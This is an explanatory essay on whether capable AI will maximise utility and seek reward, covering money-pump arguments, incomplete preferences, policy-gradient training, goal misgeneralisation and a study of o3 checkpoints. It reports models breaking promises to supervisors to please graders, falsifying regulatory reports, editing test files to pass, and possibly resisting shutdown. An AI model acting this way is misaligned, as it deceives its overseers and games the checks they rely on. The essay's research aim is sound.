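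The anvil problem depends on a set of hypotheses that leaves out the agent's hardware, and a language model has no such restriction. Its training text is full of data centres, power cuts and broken computers, so it can represent the fact that its outputs depend on a machine. Experiments would have to show whether it uses that knowledge when it acts. The same question matters for the prediction that capable AI will resist being switched off. Omohundro's chess robot resists because it can work out that it will win no games if it is unplugged. The original AIXI cannot represent its own unplugging as the end of its choices, so a perfect reward maximiser can lack the self-knowledge that the prediction depends on.

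## The money-pump argument that capable AI will maximise utility

AIXI maximises expected reward because Hutter defined it to do so. Training gives a neural network weights but no explicit utility function, so anyone who expects advanced AI to maximise one needs a further reason. The best-known reason is the money-pump argument. A system that does not maximise expected utility can end up paying for things it could have kept for free, and a trader could exploit this repeatedly. Proponents argue that capable systems will avoid such losses, and so will act as maximisers however their developers built them.

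Omohundro used an early version of this argument to forecast that self-improving systems would become rational economic agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the argument to a wider audience in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Both versions rely on a link between losing things for nothing and violating the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

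### The four axioms

The conditions, or axioms, apply to preferences between gambles. The notation pX + (1 − p)Z means a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise, where 0 < p < 1.

- Completeness: for any X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
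- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble pX + (1 − p)Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble qX + (1 − q)Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, whatever Z and p are.

An example shows how the axioms produce a utility function. Suppose an agent prefers a trip to the sea to a trip to the hills, and prefers the hills to staying at home. We can assign the sea a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. The agent then chooses between the hills for certain and a gamble that gives the sea with probability p and home otherwise. The axioms guarantee that the agent is indifferent at some value of p. If that value is 0.7, the hills have a utility of 0.7. Independence allows us to replace the hills in any larger gamble with this 70% chance of the sea. Every gamble over these three outcomes therefore reduces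 to an overall chance of the sea, and the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher chance.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains that the theorem also holds in reverse, so an agent that breaks even one of the axioms does not maximise the expected value of any utility function. But the theorem does not involve traders or losses, so the link to exploitation needs a separate argument.

### Three swaps

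The argument that capable AI will maximise utility is based on money pumps. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A plus $1, then B for C plus $1, then A for B plus $1, and the agent accepts each time. It now has A again and is $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The agent could at least have kept A and its money, whatever it ought to think of A, B and C.

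This agent is easy to exploit because it never looks ahead. Suppose instead that it looks ahead and knows all three offers in advance, and that the trader leaves after any refusal. If it held B at the last step, it would pay for A. So at the second step, holding C, it foresees that swapping C for B would lead to A, and it refuses because it prefers C to A. It ends up with C, having paid 1 in total. For this reason, Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets a harder test. His money pumps have to work on agents that knew in advance what decisions they would face, and he offers one for each of the four axioms.

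In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Adam Bales (2023) divides the argument about AI into three premises. First, a money pump supports every axiom. Second, advanced AI will not be vulnerable to money pumps. Third, knowing that an AI acts as if it maximised expected utility helps people predict its behaviour. Bales rejects all three, although he thinks a weaker version of the argument could survive.

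### An axiom without a pump

Bales objects to the first premise, arguing that nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. An agent violates continuity if, for example, it prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers B to any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. If this agent holds a gamble that gives A except for a one-in-a-million chance of C, it will pay a penny to remove the risk, and it would pay the same if the chance were one in a billion. The agent has bought something it wanted, so it has not suffered a guaranteed loss, though the purchase may look foolish.

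An advanced AI might well have preferences that violate continuity. Bales imagines one that promotes well-being and regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. A swindler could promise it infinite value for £100. The AI would still have to consider whether this was the best use of £100, given that the swindler was probably lying, so violating continuity would not necessarily make it easy to swindle.

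Some researchers want to design AI that violates continuity. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes lexicographic utilities, which rank options by the most important criterion and use the next only to break ties, so a single number per outcome cannot represent them. For instance, an agent might compare plans first by how likely it is to obey a shutdown instruction, and then by how many coins it earns. It would choose a plan under which it is certain to obey over one with a one-in-a-million chance of disobedience, even if the riskier plan earned a billion coins.

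One could drop continuity and use mathematical models that don't require it, but Bales worries that we could infer too little about behaviour from them. He gives more weight to the option of keeping continuity as an explicit simplification, as economists often do.

### Gaps in preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks the argument goes wrong at an earlier step, the assumption that preferences are complete. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he examined the theorems that writers on AI safety had cited for the claim that non-maximisers pursue dominated strategies, and found that none of them proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which use sets of bets that guarantee a loss, concern exploitation, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem shows that undominated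 policies maximise expected utility, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Omohundro overlooked completeness in his derivation.

Completeness is easy to overlook as an assumption, because an agent that has to choose between two things will always choose something. But an agent can lack a preference in two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either one if you add a dollar to it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may be unable to rank them, and adding a dollar to the egg may not settle the choice. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

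The money pump for completeness starts with an agent that has the egg. A trader offers the album for it, and the agent may accept because it prefers neither. The trader then offers the egg minus one dollar in exchange for the album. The agent has no preference between these either, so it may accept again and end up with one dollar less than it started with.

Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent turned down the egg when it took the album, so it now refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album, having lost nothing. The rule never makes it act against a preference, because it had no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar. Thornley shows that this holds generally for agents that know what trades are coming, can reason backwards from later choices, and have transitive strict preferences.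 Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they cannot be relied on against an agent with incomplete preferences.

Bales, however, suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves. He bases his own argument on continuity instead.

Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to make AI safer. If an agent has complete preferences, almost any small advantage will make it prefer running for longer or shutting down sooner, so it will have a reason to resist the off switch or to press it. It avoids both only if it is exactly indifferent, and a slight change in circumstances would end that indifference but not a preferential gap.

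This works only if the gap lasts. An agent that follows Thornley's rule picks up restrictions as it goes, and critics worry that it will gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proved that agents using a related rule for choosing among plans never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when chance affects the results. He compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was free to choose either at the start. For agents that cannot foresee which choices are coming, Petersen proved that some gaps remain however many choices they face.

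### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes another way to avoid exploitation. His example is a two-member committee that orders pizza and changes its order only if neither member objects. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. If the pepperoni lover's utility is listed first, plain cheese is worth (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1), and a pizza with both (1, 1).

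Suppose the committee has a mushroom pizza. If a trader offers pepperoni, the mushroom lover vetoes the swap. If the trader offers both toppings, neither member objects and the committee accepts. If the committee had started with pepperoni, it would have refused mushroom. A trader cannot take the committee's money through a cycle of trades, because each member blocks any trade that leaves them worse off. Yet no utility function over pizzas explains the committee's refusals. Refusing to swap in either direction would require mushroom and pepperoni to have equal utility, but then the committee would trade mushroom for pepperoni plus a small bonus, and the mushroom lover would veto that too.

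Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, provided they contain no cycles. His main real-world example was a financial market. Markets are hard to exploit, but a market's overall preferences depend on how wealth is divided among its traders, and traders do not transfer wealth to one another to settle what those preferences should be.

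He later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members of such a committee would do better by signing a contract. In their example, John gives pepperoni a utility of 3, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1, while David gives anchovy 3, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni.

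Suppose they start with mushroom on half of evenings and anchovy on the other half. On mushroom evenings someone offers them anchovy, and on anchovy evenings someone offers pepperoni. With the vetoes in place, nothing changes, so John's average utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If both give up these vetoes in advance, they still eat anchovy half the time, but they eat pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. John then averages 2 and David 2.5.

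If one kind of offer is more common, the contract can use chance to restore the balance. With anchovy on 80% of evenings and mushroom on 20%, John gives up his veto entirely and David gives up his with a probability of one quarter. A fifth of all evenings then move from mushroom to anchovy, and another fifth from anchovy to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell argue that after enough contracts like this, the group will act as a single utility maximiser.

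Thornley replied that the contract fixes a flaw in the veto rule rather than in incomplete preferences. The veto rule considers one trade at a time, but an agent with the same incomplete preferences could compare whole sequences of trades and reject any sequence that is worse than another for one member and no better for the other. This agent would make both trades without a contract if it knew that anchovy would lead to pepperoni. If it had no idea that pepperoni was coming, missing out on it would give the agent no reason to change its preferences.

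Wentworth objected that real agents are usually in between, since they can plan for the future without knowing which offers they will get. Thornley answered that such an agent can treat an uncertain offer as a gamble. If there is an even chance that someone will later offer pepperoni for anchovy, accepting anchovy now amounts to a gamble between the two, which the agent can compare with mushroom in the usual way. This seems to answer the objection in principle, though the agent has to do a lot of calculation.

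Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer shaping a short-sighted agent can sometimes gain by completing the agent's preferences, at least if some trades are more likely than others. Training could fill the designer's role, and he grants that it may make gaps in the agent's preferences hard to preserve. Experiments will therefore have to show whether such gaps survive in learned systems.

### Would capable AI avoid exploitation?

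The second premise Bales challenges is that advanced AI will not be open to money pumps. The argument for it is that developers, market competition and eventually AI itself will make systems more competent, and exploitable preferences would hinder this. Levine cautiously suggests that, over time, competition may select for agents that are well modelled as maximising something.

Company boards also face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose three board members rank three plans from best to worst: Alice ranks them Z, X, Y; Bob ranks them X, Y, Z; and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards presumably vote this way because they are seldom money-pumped or because voting has other advantages.

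Bales argues that immunity to money pumps is less useful than it seems. An agent's weakness harms it only if somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and can offer the right trades. Swindlers usually rely on lies, threats or better information, which work just as well on a perfect expected utility maximiser. Achieving immunity through exact maximisation is also computationally intractable in a detailed world, and developers could put the same effort into teaching the system about finance.

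An AI with circular preferences might even have reason to keep them. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it designs a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to swap C for A, which the designer regards as paying to make things worse.

The argument still supports a weaker claim, that AI systems face pressure towards maximising utility. Bales expects development to push them towards approximate maximisation, mostly in situations that come up often and where exploitation is a real danger. It is unclear how strong this pressure is in current training, since few training tasks include a trader who punishes inconsistency.

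### When every history maximises something

Bales's third objection is that even if advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility, we learn nothing from this, because all behaviour fits the description. A utility function that depends on the time of day can fit even the agent that paid 3 to get back to A. Perhaps it valued C most at one o'clock, B most at two and A most at three. Its preferences would then not be circular, and it would have got what it wanted each time. One can also make any behaviour, even a stone's lying still, count as maximising utility by assigning 1 to the history that actually happened and 0 to every other. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits this point to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah.

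This also weakens a common reply to Thornley, that an agent following his rule is equivalent to a maximiser with a utility function over whole histories. Even if so, the agent that loses money in the money pump is also equivalent to such a maximiser, so the equivalence doesn't distinguish the two.

The theorem has content because it starts from a fixed list of outcomes. The money pump likewise works only if the A at the end counts as the same outcome as the A at the beginning. A utility function yields predictions only if we restrict what it can depend on.

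One restriction is that utility can depend only on the final state of the world. The agent that paid 3 then fails the test if it values money, because it could have finished with A and kept the 3. But this restriction also excludes people who care about keeping promises, since whether they kept a promise depends on the past, and no money pump shows that they are making a mistake.

Bales suggests looking for simple utility functions. A function that singles out one exact history takes about as long to write down as the history itself, so a limit on length would exclude most of the trivial cases. But "follow the last instruction" is also short, and an AI with that goal might not resist shutdown.

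A third restriction is broad scope. An AI that gains 1 unit of utility for every chess game won, anywhere and at any time, could obviously win more games by surviving and acquiring more computers. Bales agrees that this would be an important prediction. However, the prediction depends on the AI's far-reaching goal, and avoiding money pumps does nothing to show that an AI would have such a goal.

The argument must also limit what the agent can be assumed to believe. Otherwise, the agent that paid 3 could have been maximising expected utility, if it was convinced that the trader would give it a fortune after the third swap.

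In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues against Shah for the weaker conclusion that these arguments imply some pressure on AI to consistently make certain favoured outcomes more likely. Such pressure is compatible with everything above, but its strength and direction depend on what the system initially cares about.

The most useful restriction is probably to fix the list of outcomes in advance, fit a utility function to some of a system's choices, and test whether it predicts the rest. Researchers have begun to do this with language models. A function that predicts well could still cover only a few kinds of outcome or a short period, so forecasting whether a system will resist shutdown or acquire resources also requires evidence about the function's scope. Bales suspects that the goals advanced AI systems develop, if any, may matter more than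 whether a formal model of maximisation fits them, and he suggests studying current training methods for clues.

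## Game-playing networks and what reward training produces

Bales suggests studying training itself, and games are a good place to do this because the score is explicit and researchers can change a rule and see what a trained network does next. Many game-playing networks learn through a policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that directly adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. AI companies use methods from the same family to train language models.

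### One update, step by step

The corridor with two coins is small enough to show a whole update. Take the earlier network at a discount of 0.9, which walks with probability q for a return of 1.458 and otherwise takes the near coin for a return of 1. Suppose it has a single weight θ, which sets q:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

When θ is 0, q is 0.5, and a higher θ means a higher q.

For each run, the training program computes q and draws an action with that probability. The run then plays out and yields a return G. The program compares G with a baseline b, typically an average of recent returns, and changes the weight by

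Δθ = α × (G − b) × d log π(a) / dθ.

Here α is a step size, and π(a) is the probability the network gave to the action it took. The last factor gives the direction to move the weight to make that action more likely. It equals 1 − q for walking and −q for taking the near coin.

Let α be 1 and b be 1.229, halfway between the two returns. If the network walks, its return is 0.229 above the baseline, and θ rises by 0.229 × 0.5, or about 0.115. If it takes the near coin, its return is 0.229 below the baseline, but the last factor is now −0.5, so θ rises by the same amount. Either way, q goes from 0.5 to about 0.529. After a few hundred such updates, it is above 0.99. The same rule applies to a real network with millions or billions of weights, where back-propagation finds the last factor for each weight.

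Much cruder learning rules can work too. *Watch a Brain Learn* (Bhatia and Banerjee, 2026) describes a simulated creature called a spark, whose brain has two neurons for eyes and two that move its flippers. Three numbers set its wiring: the strength of connections on the same side of the body, the strength of connections that cross over, and a drive that sets its speed in the dark. Before each try, these numbers change a little at random. If the spark then gets more light than it did on earlier tries, the wiring shifts in the direction of that change. The spark can learn to steer into the light this way, but its brain is too simple to contain a goal of scoring highly, since the three numbers only determine how its flippers move in light and dark.

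### Why reward need not become the goal

In both examples, the reward affects the weights only by setting the size and direction of each change. The corridor network never receives the reward as an input, and the formula stores no description of what the reward was for. This is the starting point of an influential 2022 argument in AI safety that policy-gradient training will not generally produce systems whose main aim is reward.

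Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a cleaning robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press delivers a reward. The robot aims for reward, in the sense the argument needs, if it would reliably choose a button press without tidying over tidying without a button press. While the robot was learning, the computations that led to button presses were about rubbish, bins and its own arm, so the updates strengthened those computations. The robot may later work out that the button causes the updates, but this gives it no reason to press the button. A robot that cares about tidying has a reason not to press it, because doing so would train the robot to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

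Training selects networks for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for everything that reliably went with the reward, so the resulting networks need not aim for reward. If all the bins were red, training also selected for approaching red things.

The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy don't resolve this question either, because they typically assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A real robot can't do that, since some of those actions would wreck it. If it never presses the button, training can't update it for doing so.

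The argument is about what is likely, and it does not rule out a system that seeks reward. If a system acted on a thought about reward and reward followed, the update would strengthen that thought along with the rest of the computation that led to the action. A network that starts from random weights has no such thoughts at first, but a language model has already learned from a great deal of text about tests, marks and rewards. Critics add that a policy gradient could produce a network with its own procedure for seeking reward, even though the update rule contains none.

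### Search and stored answers

The argument covers networks trained by a policy gradient, but not AIXI, which is a direct optimiser designed to maximise reward. Policy-gradient networks are amortised optimisers, meaning that training takes a lot of computation but each choice afterwards takes only a pass through the network.

Direct optimisation requires computation each time the agent chooses an action, and the amount can grow very quickly. If every position in a game offers 30 moves, looking six moves ahead means considering 30⁶ sequences, or 729 million. Chance, hidden information and a wider range of actions make search harder still, so search has done best in board games and other settings with known rules.

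AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes in a position, gives each move a probability, and estimates who will win. The search then explores sequences of moves, concentrating on those the network rates highly and using the network's estimates instead of following every line to the end of the game. If this narrowed the choice to three moves per position, looking six moves ahead would involve only 3⁶, or 729, sequences.

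AlphaZero's search usually finds better moves than its network's first guess. The training program adjusts the network to bring its guesses closer to the search's choices and its estimates of the outcome closer to the actual results. The next search starts from the improved network, so training repeatedly turns the results of direct optimisation into amortised skill.

The difference matters most in unfamiliar situations. Suppose the rules of chess changed so that the player who gets checkmated wins. A pure search program needs one edit, to reverse the scores of finished games, and it will play the new game as well as its computing power allows. A network that plays without search will keep choosing moves that were good under the old rules until someone retrains it. AlphaZero would be in between. Its search could use the new rule, but its network would still steer the search towards moves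 that were good under the old one, and would evaluate positions based on games in which both sides were trying to give checkmate.

Amortisation has both advantages and drawbacks for safety. A direct optimiser with a mistaken scoring rule can act on it in ways it never has before, and more computing power makes it better at doing so. An amortised system tends to stay closer to the behaviour it learned, and its developers can influence that behaviour by choosing the training data as well as the reward. In a new situation, though, its behaviour depends on how the network generalises.

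A single pass through a language model is amortised optimisation. When the model writes out several options and compares them before answering, it is doing a simple kind of direct optimisation, though every step still relies on amortised skill.

### The coin at the end of the level

A network that generalises badly may become incompetent, or it may stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The standard example is a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent in a platform game was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully and ran to the end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026)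 cites the experiment as a case of right outputs for the wrong reasons.

Langosco and colleagues also used a maze game with keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while collecting a key earned nothing by itself. In training, chests outnumbered keys. With three keys and ten chests, for example, every key can open a chest, so an agent loses nothing by collecting all the keys it can see. In the test, keys outnumbered chests. With ten keys and three chests, seven keys are useless, but the agents kept collecting more keys than they could use.

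The update rule explains why this can happen. In the platform game, every successful run went both to the coin and to the right, so training rewarded both behaviours equally. The network picked up whichever was easier to learn. Networks that take no actions can fail in the same way. Højmark and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

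The games were simple and the networks were small by today's standards. The experiments also do not show whether the agents had goals in any strong sense. An agent that keeps moving right could just be mapping the picture on the screen to a button press, with no representation of the end of the level. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

### Planners that nobody built

Some of the clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a network that had learned Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. The network has a memory and runs several rounds of internal computation before each move.

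The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the network's internal activity. For each square of the board, the probes could predict whether the agent would later step there or push a box from there, and in which direction. The predicted routes formed over successive rounds of computation, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The researchers could get the agent to follow a different route by editing the internal activity to represent that route. The agent also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving, as one would expect of a planner, and it began to benefit from the extra time at about the same stage of training as the plans appeared.

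Erik Jenner and colleagues found something similar in chess in 2024. They studied the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with search switched off. In positions with a single clear best line, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the activity on the squares of those future moves was also unusually disruptive to the network's choice of current move. The chess result is a weaker example of a network learning to plan from scratch, because Leela's network was trained to imitate the output of a search and the Sokoban network was not.

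Planning also appears in environments that are less like puzzles. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained model-free agents with memory in ForageWorld, a simulation where they had to explore, remember patches of food and stay alive in arenas newly generated by a program. The agents learned to explore in a structured way, kept track of several properties of each patch, and showed what the researchers call implicit planning. The researchers needed methods from neuroscience to find this, because the reward totals alone did not reveal it. They compare the behaviour to that of foraging insects and rodents.

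So a trained system can contain a planner even if nobody designed one into it. In the terms used earlier, amortised training can produce some direct optimisation. But these planners are narrow. The Sokoban network plans how to get boxes onto targets, and the experiments give no evidence that it represents its reward or would plan for anything else that brought reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

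Language models are a harder test for the 2022 argument because they can represent the process that rewards them. A grader is whatever scores a system's output, such as a program that runs tests on a model's code. Reward-seeking means acting to score well with the grader, whatever it is, because it is the grader. It differs from reward hacking, which is getting a high score by an unintended trick. A model might learn to skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering the grader. A reward-seeker may still behave well if it believes that good behaviour scores best.

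This last possibility makes reward-seeking hard to detect. A model that aims to please the grader and one that aims to do what its developers intended act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is a study by OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research. To tell the two apart, it changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed too.

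To give each model the new belief, Højmark and colleagues trained it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, written as though the claims were true. The documents described only what various people and programs preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the model had no example to copy. The researchers could not just put the belief in the prompt, because their claims were false and often implausible, and a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. In one trial a model sided with the users against the stated grader because it reasoned that graders would reward this.

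A single new belief would still prove little. Suppose the documents say that graders favour list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and the model starts using them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The study therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

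gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the other authority prefers them.

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be about zero for a model unaffected by either authority, and negative for one that followed the users' preference over the grader's.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps favoured the intended authority for all three versions. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version, and note that the original model already leaned the same way.

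### The o3 training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the training of OpenAI's o3, a language model that reasons in writing before it answers. They came from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Each checkpoint was copied 36 times, and each copy was trained separately on one combination of three features of programming style, six pairs of authorities (including a fictional EU regulation as a control) and two directions for each pair.

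Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from early to late checkpoints. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to all authorities. The rise was clear on two of the four main task sets, and results were mixed on the other two.

Programming style has no moral weight, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then could not finish its task without it. In one condition, the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the two preferences were swapped. The model broke its promise at the following rates.

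| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Most of its gap therefore comes from the other condition, where it became honest after learning that honesty scores well, even though it also learned that its developers' leadership wanted the task finished. In a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

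Sometimes the written reasoning is explicit. One late copy wrote that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but that its grade would probably depend on the programming tests. It made the promise and then used the tool. Højmark and colleagues chose this example for its clarity. They don't use such reasoning as a measure, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down.

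They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with rewards for passing programming tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On list comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the cheating models seem to have learned something broader than that trick.

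Højmark and colleagues summarise related signs that Anthropic has found inside its own models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which is some evidence that the representation helped it score well.

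The o3 trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents might also have unintended effects on a model, but these would explain the results only if they grew over the run and favoured the grader in particular.

At least one attempt to reproduce the effect has failed. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find it in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. Perhaps Olmo's training did not make it a reward-seeker. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up. The failure is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect, but it casts less doubt on the o3 result.

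### Why variety might favour the grader

If reward-seeking grows in training, it may be because it works almost everywhere. Suppose a model trains on several games, each with its own winning habit that is useless in the others. A general strategy, "work out what scores points and do that", wins them all. At the start, each habit has a weight of 100 in its own game and the general strategy has a weight of 1. Each round of training on a game doubles the weights of that game's habit and the general strategy.

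After ten rounds on a single game, the habit and the general strategy have both doubled ten times, so the habit is still 100 times stronger. If the same ten rounds cover ten different games, each habit doubles once, to 200, while the general strategy doubles ten times, to 1,024, which makes it about five times as strong as any habit.

In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough diversity can make it dominate even when it starts out very rare. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the diversity needed for it to dominate by roughly the same factor.

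The second is Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and reports tests on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that more varied training, with compute fixed, favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. This matters because developers often hope that variety will prevent goal misgeneralisation. Putting the coin in different places teaches an agent that running right is not enough, but it cannot expose an agent that works out where the reward is each time.

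However, "do what the user is asking for" is also a strategy that works across environments, and in the example above it would double just as often. Varied environments discourage narrow habits, but variety does not by itself favour the grader over the user. Reward-seeking gains its advantage from graders' mistakes. Suppose a grader rewards the wrong thing in 5% of tasks. A model that always does what the user wants scores 0.95 on average, and one that always does what the grader rewards scores 1. If a model takes the second approach with probability q, its expected score is 0.95 + 0.05q, so a policy gradient increases q. With a perfect grader, the expected score is 1 for any q, so the gradient no longer increases it. Better graders should therefore weaken the pressure towards reward-seeking, though they would not remove an existing tendency.

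### How close is this to the ideal agent?

In one respect, the late o3 checkpoint looks more like the ideal agent than the early one does. An ideal agent's goal is separate from its beliefs about how to achieve it, so its actions change when a relevant belief changes. The corridor network that keeps walking to an empty cell lacks this structure. The late checkpoint has at least some of it, since a new belief about the grader was enough to change whether it did what it had said it would do.

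This is compatible with the core of the 2022 argument. The update rule still does not by itself make reward a network's goal, and the platform-game agent is still a good example of what can happen when a network is trained from scratch. But a language model already has a concept of graders when reinforcement learning begins, and training can strengthen whatever use it makes of that concept. The argument's broader forecast that reward will seldom be a main aim of trained systems now looks doubtful for language models after heavy reinforcement learning.

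The case for a single fixed goal is much weaker. A gap is an average over many attempts, so a model that considers the grader on some attempts and follows habits on others would also show one. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks. They allow that the same model might think about graders when programming and rely on habits of pleasing the user in ordinary conversation. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current systems as "still somewhat incoherent", though it increasingly resembles an attempt to do well in training and evaluations.

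Reward may not be quite the right description of the goal either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that several similar motivations are at least as plausible and carry different risks. The o3 experiments do not distinguish between them. They also cannot show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. A model that values approval for its own sake might accept retraining as long as compliance scored well, but one that seeks approval as a means would have a reason to please its overseers only while they had power over it. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, from the team behind the o3 study, begins by asking whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align, and finds the strongest grounds for worry in models that seek approval as a means.

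## Language models' choices tested against utility theory

The o3 experiments changed a model's beliefs and recorded how it then behaved. Other researchers instead ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and look for a single utility function that fits its answers. They set the list of outcomes in advance and test the function on choices they did not use to fit it, so it cannot fit just any behaviour.

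### From answers to a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some describe the model receiving something, such as a kayak or $500,000, and others describe events in the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid strike. In each prompt, the researchers presented two outcomes, labelled A and B, and told the model to reply with only the letter of the one it preferred. A model's replies can vary, so they sent each prompt ten times. They also swapped the order of the options.

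The order of the outcomes matters because some models lean towards one letter. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. If a model always answers A, combining the two orders gives an even split between the outcomes, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. Their fitted utilities predicted held-back choices better when they combined the orders.

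An even split could also mean that the model has a preferential gap, as with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. A forced choice between two fixed options cannot distinguish a preferential gap from indifference, because doing so requires slightly improving one of the options.

To allow for varying answers, Mazeika and colleagues treat the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

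P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

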